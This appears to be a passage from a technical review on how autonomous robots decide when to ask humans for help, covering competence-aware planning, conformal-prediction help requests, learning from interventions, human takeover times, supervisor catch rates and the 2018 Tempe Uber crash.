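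The journal version also simplified its simulations by making either manual control or unsupervised operation the best level in every situation. The two middle levels helped the car learn but were never the right long-term choice. The results therefore show that a robot can learn which situations suit manual control and which suit unsupervised operation, but not that it can recognize when approval or supervision should be permanent.

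### When the human reacts to something the robot ignores

A robot can mistake a consistent human for an inconsistent one if its planner leaves out what the human is reacting to. Suppose a parked van blocks the robot's view 70% of the time, and the crosswalk operator refuses every crossing when it does and approves all the others. The planner has no information about vans, so the operator appears to refuse 70% of the robot's requests at random.

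A request carries a penalty of 2. A refusal adds 3, and the human then has to take over, which adds another 10. With 70% of requests refused, the average penalty for asking is 11.1. The penalty for manual control from the start is only 10, so the robot chooses it for every crossing. It then gets no more approvals or refusals, so it cannot discover its mistake. If the planner included vans, the robot would hand over control when one was there and ask when the road was clear, with an average penalty of 7.6.

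In a simulation by Basich and colleagues, one passenger took control if the car held up traffic behind it, but the car's planner didn't include vehicles behind. The car couldn't predict the overrides, so it settled into manual control in many situations it could have handled alone.

Their remedy is called iterative state space refinement. It draws on information that the robot's sensors already collect but the planner doesn't use:

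1. The robot looks for situations where it has plenty of feedback but still can't predict the human's response with confidence.
2. It picks one and searches the unused information, such as the weather or the time of day, for features that vary with the responses.
3. It trains a new feedback profile with each promising feature on part of its records, then tests the profiles on the rest.
4. If the best profile predicts clearly better than the current one, the planner adds that feature to its description of the world and recomputes the policy.

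The human doesn't have to answer any extra questions. Basich and colleagues also prove that the process eventually resolves every unpredictable situation if the human is consistent, feedback keeps arriving everywhere, and the robot can detect everything the human reacts to. An operator who refuses because of black ice will seem erratic to a robot that can't detect ice.

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* tested the idea on another simulated campus. The robot's planner initially included only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. To make the task harder, the researchers added misleading clues. In one building, for example, a door's color always matched its size.

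On random deliveries, the robot that could add features found the ones that mattered and reached the best level in nearly all situations. The standard robot improved by only a few percentage points. On a repeated delivery, the standard robot was at the best level in fewer than 40% of the situations it had visited. That was more than 40 percentage points behind the other robot, although the standard robot had received over 100 more signals. It also kept underestimating the cost of its deliveries. But the robot that could add features didn't discover that visibility mattered on the repeated delivery, because it used only one crosswalk and visibility there never changed.

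The journal version tested the obstacle-passing task with three simulated passengers. One distrusted the car in bad weather, one worried about traffic behind, and one was in a hurry. With refinement, the car reached the best level in all or nearly all the situations it visited, using fewer than 50 signals from each passenger. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues report in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* that experiments with a physical mobile robot also supported the method.

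Including every available feature from the start would avoid the search but make planning and learning much slower. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations, so ten features multiply it by 1,024 and leave very little feedback for each situation.

### What the prototype car added

The group also collected overrides from two safety drivers in a real prototype car, which either drove under supervision or handed over control completely. An override meant the driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving. For each driver, Basich and colleagues calculated how strongly three kinds of override correlated with 11 features in the car's model.

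The two drivers reacted to different things. One feature, for example, had a correlation of 0.29 with one kind of override for the first driver and almost none for the second. The paper states that no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction, and concludes that it is hard to list in advance everything people react to. However, its table shows two stronger correlations for the second driver, −0.41 and −0.55.

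Weak correlations don't prove that features are missing, either. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, pedestrians are present 20% of the time regardless of the weather, and a driver brakes only when both are true. Each feature's correlation with braking is then only about 0.41, even though the two together explain every override.

The work on the car therefore showed qualitatively that people differ and that even experts struggle to anticipate their reasons. In a 2020 summary, Basich mentions that the group ran an early version of the system on a working prototype, but gives no results from it. All the figures on how fast a competence-aware system learns come from simulated humans.

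### Robots that assess themselves

A robot can also judge its chances without human feedback, by checking whether events match its predictions. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon and colleagues (2023) gave a small wheeled robot a detailed simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before setting off, the robot simulated the trip ten times and used the results to calculate its confidence that it would arrive within a time limit.

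During the trip, the robot compared its position with the simulator's predictions once a second. It calculated a "surprise index", which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed. The index is near 1 when the trip is going as expected and falls toward 0 as the robot's position becomes less likely. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a position two standard deviations from the expected one has an index of about 0.05. Whenever the index fell below a chosen threshold, the robot simulated the rest of the trip again, including any obstacles its camera had found, and reported its new confidence.

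The researchers ran 20 trips under each of three conditions, both in simulation and with a real robot. In the real trials, the robot drove over sandbags that were in its simulator, drove over sandbags that weren't, or found its path blocked by an unexpected box. The index was significantly lower in both unexpected cases. A separate simulation showed that a more sensitive threshold made the robot's confidence more accurate but required more computing. Each check took about 0.003 seconds, while each full reassessment took about 46 seconds, a delay that would be acceptable for a delivery robot waiting at the curb but not for one in the middle of the road.

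Conlon and colleagues then demonstrated the system with a human supervisor in ten runs. A box blocked the robot's path, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, and the robot could not steer around obstacles by itself, so the right decision was obvious. The runs show that the parts work together, but not that the reports would improve an ordinary operator's decisions.

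Evidence is mixed on whether a robot's confidence reports help people. Conlon and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which reports given before a task improved people's decisions and performance. But according to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), in earlier work by Conlon and colleagues, reports that didn't allow for the operator's expertise caused problems with trust and performance, especially among novices, who ignored them.

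Self-assessment measures the robot alone, so it can detect problems that learning from feedback would miss. A delivery robot with a slipping wheel could detect this on its next crossing, even with nobody watching. But self-assessment would not reveal that the robot's operator objects to crossings near a school at closing time. Its accuracy also depends on the simulator and the sensors. If the camera misses an approaching car, the simulator will leave the car out too, and the robot will overestimate its chance of crossing safely.

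### When people change

The convergence theorem assumes that the human's response probabilities stay the same. Basich and colleagues accept that people will respond differently as they get to know a robot, but argue that their responses will become stable as long as the robot's abilities don't change. They suggest training people beforehand and giving them standard criteria for how to respond.

More recent experiments suggest that the robot's own behavior keeps influencing people. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collecting objects could either try alone or ask its human supervisor for help, and the supervisor could step in if the robot seemed about to fail. The robot estimated the supervisor's trust from their behavior and planned accordingly. It performed better than a robot using the best policy that ignored trust. Asking for help with difficult objects could increase the supervisor's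 trust and so may make later overrides less likely, an effect that a feedback profile with fixed probabilities can't represent.

When people intervene also depends on what the robot shows them. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) found that people intervened more when a robot revealed that it had misunderstood what they wanted, and gave up control when it revealed that it had understood. The researchers changed the robot's learning method to account for this, which improved both the team's performance and the participants' ratings in a study with 12 people and three kitchen tasks. For a competence-aware robot, the lack of an override is probably better evidence of approval if the supervisor can see what the robot is about to do.

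People can also react to what they expect the robot to do next. A supervisor might stop the delivery robot as it approaches the curb because they think it is about to roll into the road. The robot would record this as an objection to approaching the curb. Basich's thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), proposes a way to learn from this kind of early feedback.

The quality of human help also varies, which the competence-aware simulations ignored. When Jiang and colleagues tested alerts from a four-legged robot, 63% of those from a learned rule led to an intervention followed by progress, compared with 47% of those based on fixed thresholds. In simulations based on data from 27 people, the robot using the learned rule explored 21.1 square meters per alert with help from experts and 16.7 with help from novices. The group left learning during use for future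 work. A robot that learned during use would also have to adjust as its operator's skill changed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* criticizes an earlier system by Lewis and coworkers for adapting to an operator's skill without allowing for improvement through practice.

A fleet has many operators with different habits. If one operator approves 95% of requests at a crosswalk and another approves 15%, a robot that averages the two rates will estimate 55%, which is wrong for both. Basich's thesis extends the model to several operators whose condition can change, and shows that the convergence guarantee still holds. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) also presents this line of work. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026), the planner also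 considers how its requests will affect a person's future engagement. If someone is losing interest, the robot might wait, ask for confirmation or carry on alone. This short paper leaves the experiments to a longer version.

### When the robot changes

A robot's abilities can change too, which makes old feedback misleading. Suppose an operator refused 50 crossings in a row because the robot had poor night vision, and the company then installs a better camera. If the robot gives all its records equal weight, it needs 458 approvals before it estimates the chance of approval at 90%, while a robot with no records would need eight.

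Basich suggests that after a change, the robot should return to a lower level of autonomy only in the affected situations, where it would need new feedback to regain its higher levels. Discarding all the old records would lose those that are still valid.

This works for planned changes such as a new camera, but wear and damage can go unnoticed. If the brakes wear down on a robot that already has permission to cross unsupervised, it keeps the permission and gets little or no human feedback that could reveal the problem. The surprise index could help. A robot that keeps stopping later than its simulator predicts has probably lost some of its ability, and could return to supervised operation until someone checks its brakes.

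## How do robots run by large learned models decide when to ask?

A competence-aware planner uses a list of states, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each action. Many newer robots have none of these. Some use a language-model planner, in which a large language model takes an instruction and a text description of the scene and generates the next step in words for other software to carry out. Others use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

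The probabilities these models produce are not the ones a planner needs. As *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) explains, many VLAs divide movement into small units called tokens, much as a language model divides text. The VLA gives each possible token a probability, and the robot carries out the most likely one. This probability measures how strongly the model favors a movement, which can differ a lot from the chance that the movement will work. If a VLA splits its probability between grasping a cup from the left and from the right, it looks uncertain even if both grasps would succeed. It can also put 99% on a grasp that misses the cup. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) adds that token scores mainly reflect the model's choice among tokens and reflect little about disturbances in the outside world.

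### Turning confidence into a question

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses a language model's confidence without assuming it is accurate. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and adds an option E for anything not listed. It then prompts the model to choose the right letter and records the probability of each. It compares letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

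The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works even when the model's probabilities are wrong:

1. Collect $N$ example situations, typical of the robot's work, and label the right answer in each.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
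3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The cut-off is 1 minus that score.

With 99 examples and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. If its options have confidences of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, two remain, and the robot asks which bowl to use. A model that did better on the examples might have a 90th smallest score of 0.60, which would raise the cut-off to 0.40. Only one option would then remain, and the robot would act without asking.

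This works because the score of a new situation from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. If it is, the right answer is within the cut-off, and the robot either picks it or offers it to the person. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a worse model asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favor options D and E, the robot's plans still met an 85% target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

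For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave the right answer at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. In one test, a real robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. With a 75% target, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. But the robot using KnowNo asked for help in 92% of the trials.

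### What the guarantee leaves out

The target is an average over situations like the calibration examples, so meeting it doesn't guarantee the same success rate on unclear instructions. If one instruction in five is unclear, a robot can reach 90% overall by getting every clear instruction right and half of the unclear ones wrong.

It is also an average over all the sets of examples the designers might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the true success rate could easily be 87% or 93%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which gave them 99% confidence that the success rate with their own set would meet the target. Labeling the examples took 1.5 to 4 hours.

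The guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves to a household where the appliances are different or people give vaguer instructions. It also holds only if the helper answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks.

Conformal prediction also doesn't account for how disruptive a question is or how harmful a mistake could be. At the same confidence levels, the robot asks as readily at three in the morning as at noon, and as readily about which cup to put on a shelf as about which bowl to put in a microwave.

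### Detecting trouble in a stream of movements

KnowNo needs a short list of options, which a VLA doesn't have. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) point out in *INSIGHT* that a VLA produces long strings of tokens and its errors often build up gradually, for example as the gripper drifts away from an object. They tried to use the tokens to predict when a robot arm needed help.

A robot arm ran a vision-language-action model called π0-FAST in a toy kitchen, doing tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. For each token the model produced, the system recorded four measures of uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many alternatives. A small neural network used these measures from the whole sequence of tokens to estimate whether the robot needed help at that step.

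The researchers trained one version of the network on individual steps, using labels from an annotator who marked every movement that made no progress. They trained another only on whether each attempt succeeded, which is much easier to label. For comparison, they applied conformal prediction to a single entropy score per step, with a target of missing at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The table shows how well each detector matched the annotator's labels under familiar conditions.

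| Detector | Share of needed requests it made | Share of its requests that were needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labeled steps | 78% | 80% | 89% |
| Network trained on outcomes only | 19% | 85% | 76% |
| Conformal prediction on entropy | 82% | 32% | 48% |

Conformal prediction missed only 18% of the steps that needed help, which met its target, but about two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. Its guarantee limits missed cases but doesn't make a weak signal more informative. The network that read the whole sequence had a better signal but came with no guarantee.

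In live runs, the network trained on labeled steps asked for help at 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones. All the detectors did worse when the researchers changed the objects or the layout. Karli and colleagues tested whether the requests matched the labels, but not whether a person's help would then have let the robot complete the task.

A robot can also ask at a particular stage of the task. In *Assistron* (2026), a VLA moves an arm toward an object and gives the user control of the gripper just before contact, because VLAs tend to be imprecise at that stage. The robot doesn't have to interpret token probabilities, but it needs the user's help for easy grasps as well as hard ones.

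### Unclear instructions and missing skills

A robot may be uncertain because it doesn't know what the user wants or because it can't do the task. A short answer from the user solves the first problem, but the second may require someone to take the controls. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) present a system that tells the two problems apart.

The system generates ten possible movement sequences for a robot arm. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see, simulates each sequence, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. A vision-language model then assigns a probability to each described outcome and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction sets the probability cut-off for keeping an option. If one outcome remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the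 above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and later trains on the corrections.

The vision-language model tended to be overconfident. When a user asked for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sequences used the right-hand hole, the model would pick that hole without accounting for the possibility that the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model list the user's possible intentions before judging the outcomes under each one.

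In a test of the system, a real Franka arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, with a target success rate of 85%. The table shows the success rates for unclear instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin".

| System | Success with unclear instructions |
|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 35% |
| Vision-language model picks a movement, uncalibrated | 50% |
| Calibrated, and can ask questions | 65% |
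| Also trained on human corrections | 80% |

The final system succeeded 90% of the time with clear instructions and averaged exactly 85%, though there were only 20 trials of each kind. It fell slightly short of the target when inserting a block and in a simulated task, because the world model predicted precise contact poorly.

In the cup task, human intervention made up about 6% of the robot's steps with the researchers' system, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. Disagreement is a poor trigger because the copies may prefer different grasps that would all work. The researchers counted each question as one step of intervention, so the comparison favors their system if answering a question is more of a burden than one step of intervening.

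### Calibrating on whole tasks

Small errors can add up to a failed task even if no single movement looks alarming. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore calibrated their system on complete attempts at a task. Before each movement, the model looks up similar expert demonstrations in a memory. A separate network predicts how far the model's movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help if the predicted difference exceeds a threshold.

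To choose the threshold, the researchers tried ten candidates on 200 simulated tasks each. Each candidate needed its own runs because asking at a different moment changes what happens next. They kept only the thresholds that met the failure limit with enough statistical confidence, then chose the one at which the robot asked for help least often.

If the limit is a 20% failure rate and the researchers want 95% confidence across all ten candidates, a threshold passes this test only if at most 25 of its 200 calibration runs (12.5%) fail. With more runs, a threshold can pass with a failure rate closer to the limit. When the researchers increased the runs from 50 to 400, the robot asked at 46% of steps instead of 55% and succeeded about as often.

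They tested three VLAs on four sets of simulated tasks.

| Model | Success without help | Success with help | Steps at which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The robot met its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, although some targets were as low as 35%. The timing of the requests mattered. When π0-FAST asked just as often but at random moments, its success rate rose only to 65.5%.

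The "expert" in these tests was another trained model, which answered immediately and with no fatigue. A person who had to answer at half of all steps would almost be operating the arm by hand, for a gain of nine percentage points.

The test results also look low for a guarantee this strict. For the three task sets where π0-FAST had an 80% target, a threshold could pass only if at least 87.5% of its calibration runs succeeded. In the test runs, success rates were between 79% and 83%. This suggests the test situations were harder than the calibration ones, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

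### How help now reduces help later

When a person takes over, the robot gets a demonstration of what to do in a situation it was handling badly. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such situations, because skilled demonstrators don't make the robot's mistakes.

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had robots collect these corrections while limiting how much human help they used. The robot asks for help when its situation is novel, meaning several copies of its policy disagree, or risky, meaning another network predicts a low chance of success. The risk check catches moments that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The designer chooses how often the robot should ask, such as at 1% of steps, and the system sets the cut-offs for novelty and risk so that 1% of past situations exceeded each one. The robot takes back control only once the risk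 is well below the level that triggers a request, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

After training with ThriftyDAgger on a simulated ring-and-peg task, a robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. A robot whose supervisor had chosen when to intervene during training succeeded in 57, and one trained only on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 24. When the ThriftyDAgger robot could also ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. A real surgical robot using ThriftyDAgger to thread a cable around four pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

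Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as

$$B = C\,(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ the time lost to switching control and $I$ the number of human actions per takeover. In successful training runs on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions, compared with 1.49 and 20.3 when the supervisor chose the moments. By this formula, it reduced the burden only if each switch took as long as about 38 actions.

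But the formula leaves out the effort of watching the robot. In a study where 10 people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session when they asked for help and 5.1 when the supervisor had to watch for problems. Participants also had time to play a memory game between requests.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach with real robots that can share a pool of operators. The robot compares what its cameras have seen so far with successful demonstrations and calls an operator if nothing matches closely enough. This detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% across four tasks, including folding a towel and pouring marbles into a bowl. If the robot spills the marbles, it moves back to an earlier position while a person resets the scene, so that it can learn from the rest of the attempt. Over several rounds of use and retraining, the group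 reports more than a fourfold increase in success rate and more than a twofold reduction in human intervention, compared with earlier methods that need constant supervision.

Human corrections can also teach a robot bad habits. According to *ROVE* (2026), humanoid robots are so hard to control remotely that people's corrections often include hesitation and mistakes, which a robot may copy. *Q-OIL* (2026) also found that real people's corrections were far from ideal. Both systems learn from corrections without treating them as perfect examples.

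*BEE* (2026) learns which parts of a movement people correct consistently and gives the robot more freedom in the rest. Its success rate averaged 91.2% across three real tasks and a simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other learning methods. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real tasks. On five tasks with a real arm, *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate than an earlier method, HiL-SERL.

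A robot can learn more from each correction if it works out why the person intervened. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses the moment a person takes over as a clue to what they objected to, and the movements that follow as an example of what they preferred. With this method, robots got through 61.0% of a task on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and could apply the corrections to new objects and scenes.

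A robot's calibration also goes out of date as it learns. When Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to the robot's memory, the robot succeeded more often and asked for less help. But the same scene could then lead to a different movement with a different uncertainty score, so they had to recalibrate after each update. Testing ten thresholds with 200 runs each would take 2,000 runs, or about 33 hours on a real arm at one minute per run.

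### An error target or a price for help?

KnowNo sets a target error rate, and the robot asks for help as often as needed to meet it. ThriftyDAgger limits how often the robot asks, even if some errors remain. A third approach sets neither limit and has the robot ask when the expected harm avoided by asking outweighs the burden of the question.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question, 100 for putting the wrong bowl in the microwave, and 2 for putting the wrong cup on a shelf. If the robot is 62% sure of its choice, acting has an expected penalty of 38 for the bowl and 0.76 for the cup, so it should ask only about the bowl. KnowNo would ask about both if the second-best option has a confidence of 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.25. If the robot is 97% sure, KnowNo would ask about neither, but the robot should still ask about the bowl because acting has an expected penalty of 3.

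This calculation requires a robot that is right 62% of the time when its confidence is 0.62, and large models often aren't that well calibrated. An error target is therefore better when nobody trusts the model's confidence, mistakes are about equally serious and a helper is always available. Assigning explicit values to the harm from mistakes and the burden of help makes more sense when either varies widely and the robot has enough records to estimate its real success rates. A fixed budget suits an operator with limited time if the remaining mistakes are tolerable.

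Whichever rule a robot uses, its success rate means little without knowing how often it asks for help, and both rates depend on the threshold for asking. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, recommends that researchers report intervention rates along with details of the detector and its calibration data.

A designer can also set stricter error targets for more dangerous actions, such as 10% for handling cups and 1% for using the microwave, and then choose the thresholds that make the robot ask for help least often while meeting each target. It is hard to get enough data for strict targets. With conformal prediction, a 1% target needs at least 99 labeled examples of microwave use, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the worst score among them. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 examples.

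## Can a human supervisor catch the robot's mistakes?

The crosswalk example assumed that a supervisor stops 80% of the robot's would-be failures in time, but that figure was invented. When the supervisor stopped fewer than about 49% of them, supervision was never the cheapest level.

Most of the measurements come from cars, where the supervisor sits at the controls. Someone supervising a delivery robot from an office also has to cope with a delayed video feed and may be watching other robots at the same time, so they may do worse than drivers. However, a slow robot gives them more time to react.

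### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the original argument, mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including watching for rare failures. But vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

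Better automation makes a robot's mistakes harder for a supervisor to catch because they become rarer. A robot that makes 20 crossings an hour and fails on one in 50 will fail every two and a half hours on average. If engineers cut the failure rate to one in 1,000, the average time between failures rises to 50 hours, which is more than a working week.

People who aren't acting also lose track of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation. Manual skills also fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the system is faulty or their own control is clumsy. This fits the earlier finding that people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when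 automation failed.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A robot with a slipping wheel may keep correcting its steering, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong until the robot can't correct any further.

### How long it takes to resume control

Takeover time is the time from an alert or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were probably using the time they had. Only five of the studies used a real car.

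The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a video | +0.29 s |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
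| Alert with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert rest on five or fewer studies each.

The average response time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because some people take much longer. Suppose a group of drivers takes 2.7 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 20 would then need more than 5.2 seconds, and one in 100 more than 7.

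Seven seconds is a common warning time in experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found evidence that this may be too short for many drivers. A driver also needs time after taking over to steer around the problem. In the studies the review compared, the recommended warning times left an average of 6.0 seconds for this, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. To give that much warning at 100 km/h, a car would have to recognize the problem about 240 meters ahead. If the warning comes much earlier than necessary, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

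Human supervisors may also take over too late or respond in the wrong way. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), 32 people supervised a simulated car whose steering reached its limit in a curve, and all of them drifted into the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. When the car later braked for no reason, 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although the researchers had told half the group how the system worked.

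### What supervisors miss

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a test-track study, comes close to measuring the catch rate, or how often supervisors catch a mistake. Seventy-six drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object, so the catch rate was 72%.

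All 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the object when they hit it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some had been explicitly told about the system's limits. Those who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, so they saw the danger but didn't realize they had to act.

Catch rates were higher in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a simulator study by Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026). Twenty-two people made five 25-minute city drives over about two weeks. The car handled everything correctly until near the end of the fifth drive, when it failed to slow for a 10 km/h sign and a construction barricade 50 meters beyond it. The car gave no warning and its display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barricade.

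Twenty of the 22 drivers avoided it, a catch rate of 91%. With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Nineteen did nothing until they had passed the sign, and eight collided or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. The drivers had a camera system that tracked their gaze and warned them when they looked away for too long.

The drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every session. Individual glances seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though Nkusi and colleagues didn't test that trend statistically. Glances became shorter in the fifth drive, perhaps because participants suspected that something would happen in the last session, a hint that drivers on an ordinary commute wouldn't have.

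People also react later when they supervise. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), most people driving a simulator manually acted before a hazard had fully developed. When they supervised with their hands off the wheel, they acted later and had less time left before a collision.

Some people are better at taking over than others. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the main factor in whether drivers took over successfully. A planner that assumes every supervisor on a team catches mistakes at the same rate will therefore be wrong about many of them.

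Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* (2026) found that distraction made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes involving partly automated vehicles, against 9.8% for other vehicles. But the study includes only crashes that journalists chose to cover. Speeding was also more common in the automated group, so the difference may partly reflect who buys these cars.

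### When approval becomes routine

Approval-gated operation forces a person to respond to every proposal, but it doesn't guarantee attention, because people can respond without thinking. Bainbridge described plants that made operators keep a written log so that they would watch the instruments, and observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving a robot's proposal may be even less reliable as a check on attention, since clicking "yes" takes less thought than writing down a number.

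The 99% catch rate for approval in the crosswalk example was an assumption, and Basich and colleagues simulated the people who approved their robots' actions. To get a real figure, a company has to measure how its approvers perform on bad proposals separately, because how often they are right overall doesn't show how many bad proposals they catch. If 2% of a robot's proposals are bad, someone who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time and catches none of them. A careful approver who refuses 90% of the bad proposals and 3% of the good ones is right only 96.9% of the time.

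An approval system could test approvers by inserting some deliberately bad proposals that the robot would never carry out. The tests would also give approvers a reason to stay alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures because operators would stop trusting it, but telling approvers that some proposals are tests might reduce that problem.

Careful checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Someone who carefully examines the traffic before approving each crossing may do nearly as much work as someone who chooses when to cross.

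### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with one human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

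| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
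| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's software had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without detecting the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

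Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert the operator. If the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

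This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down toward it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and up about one second before.

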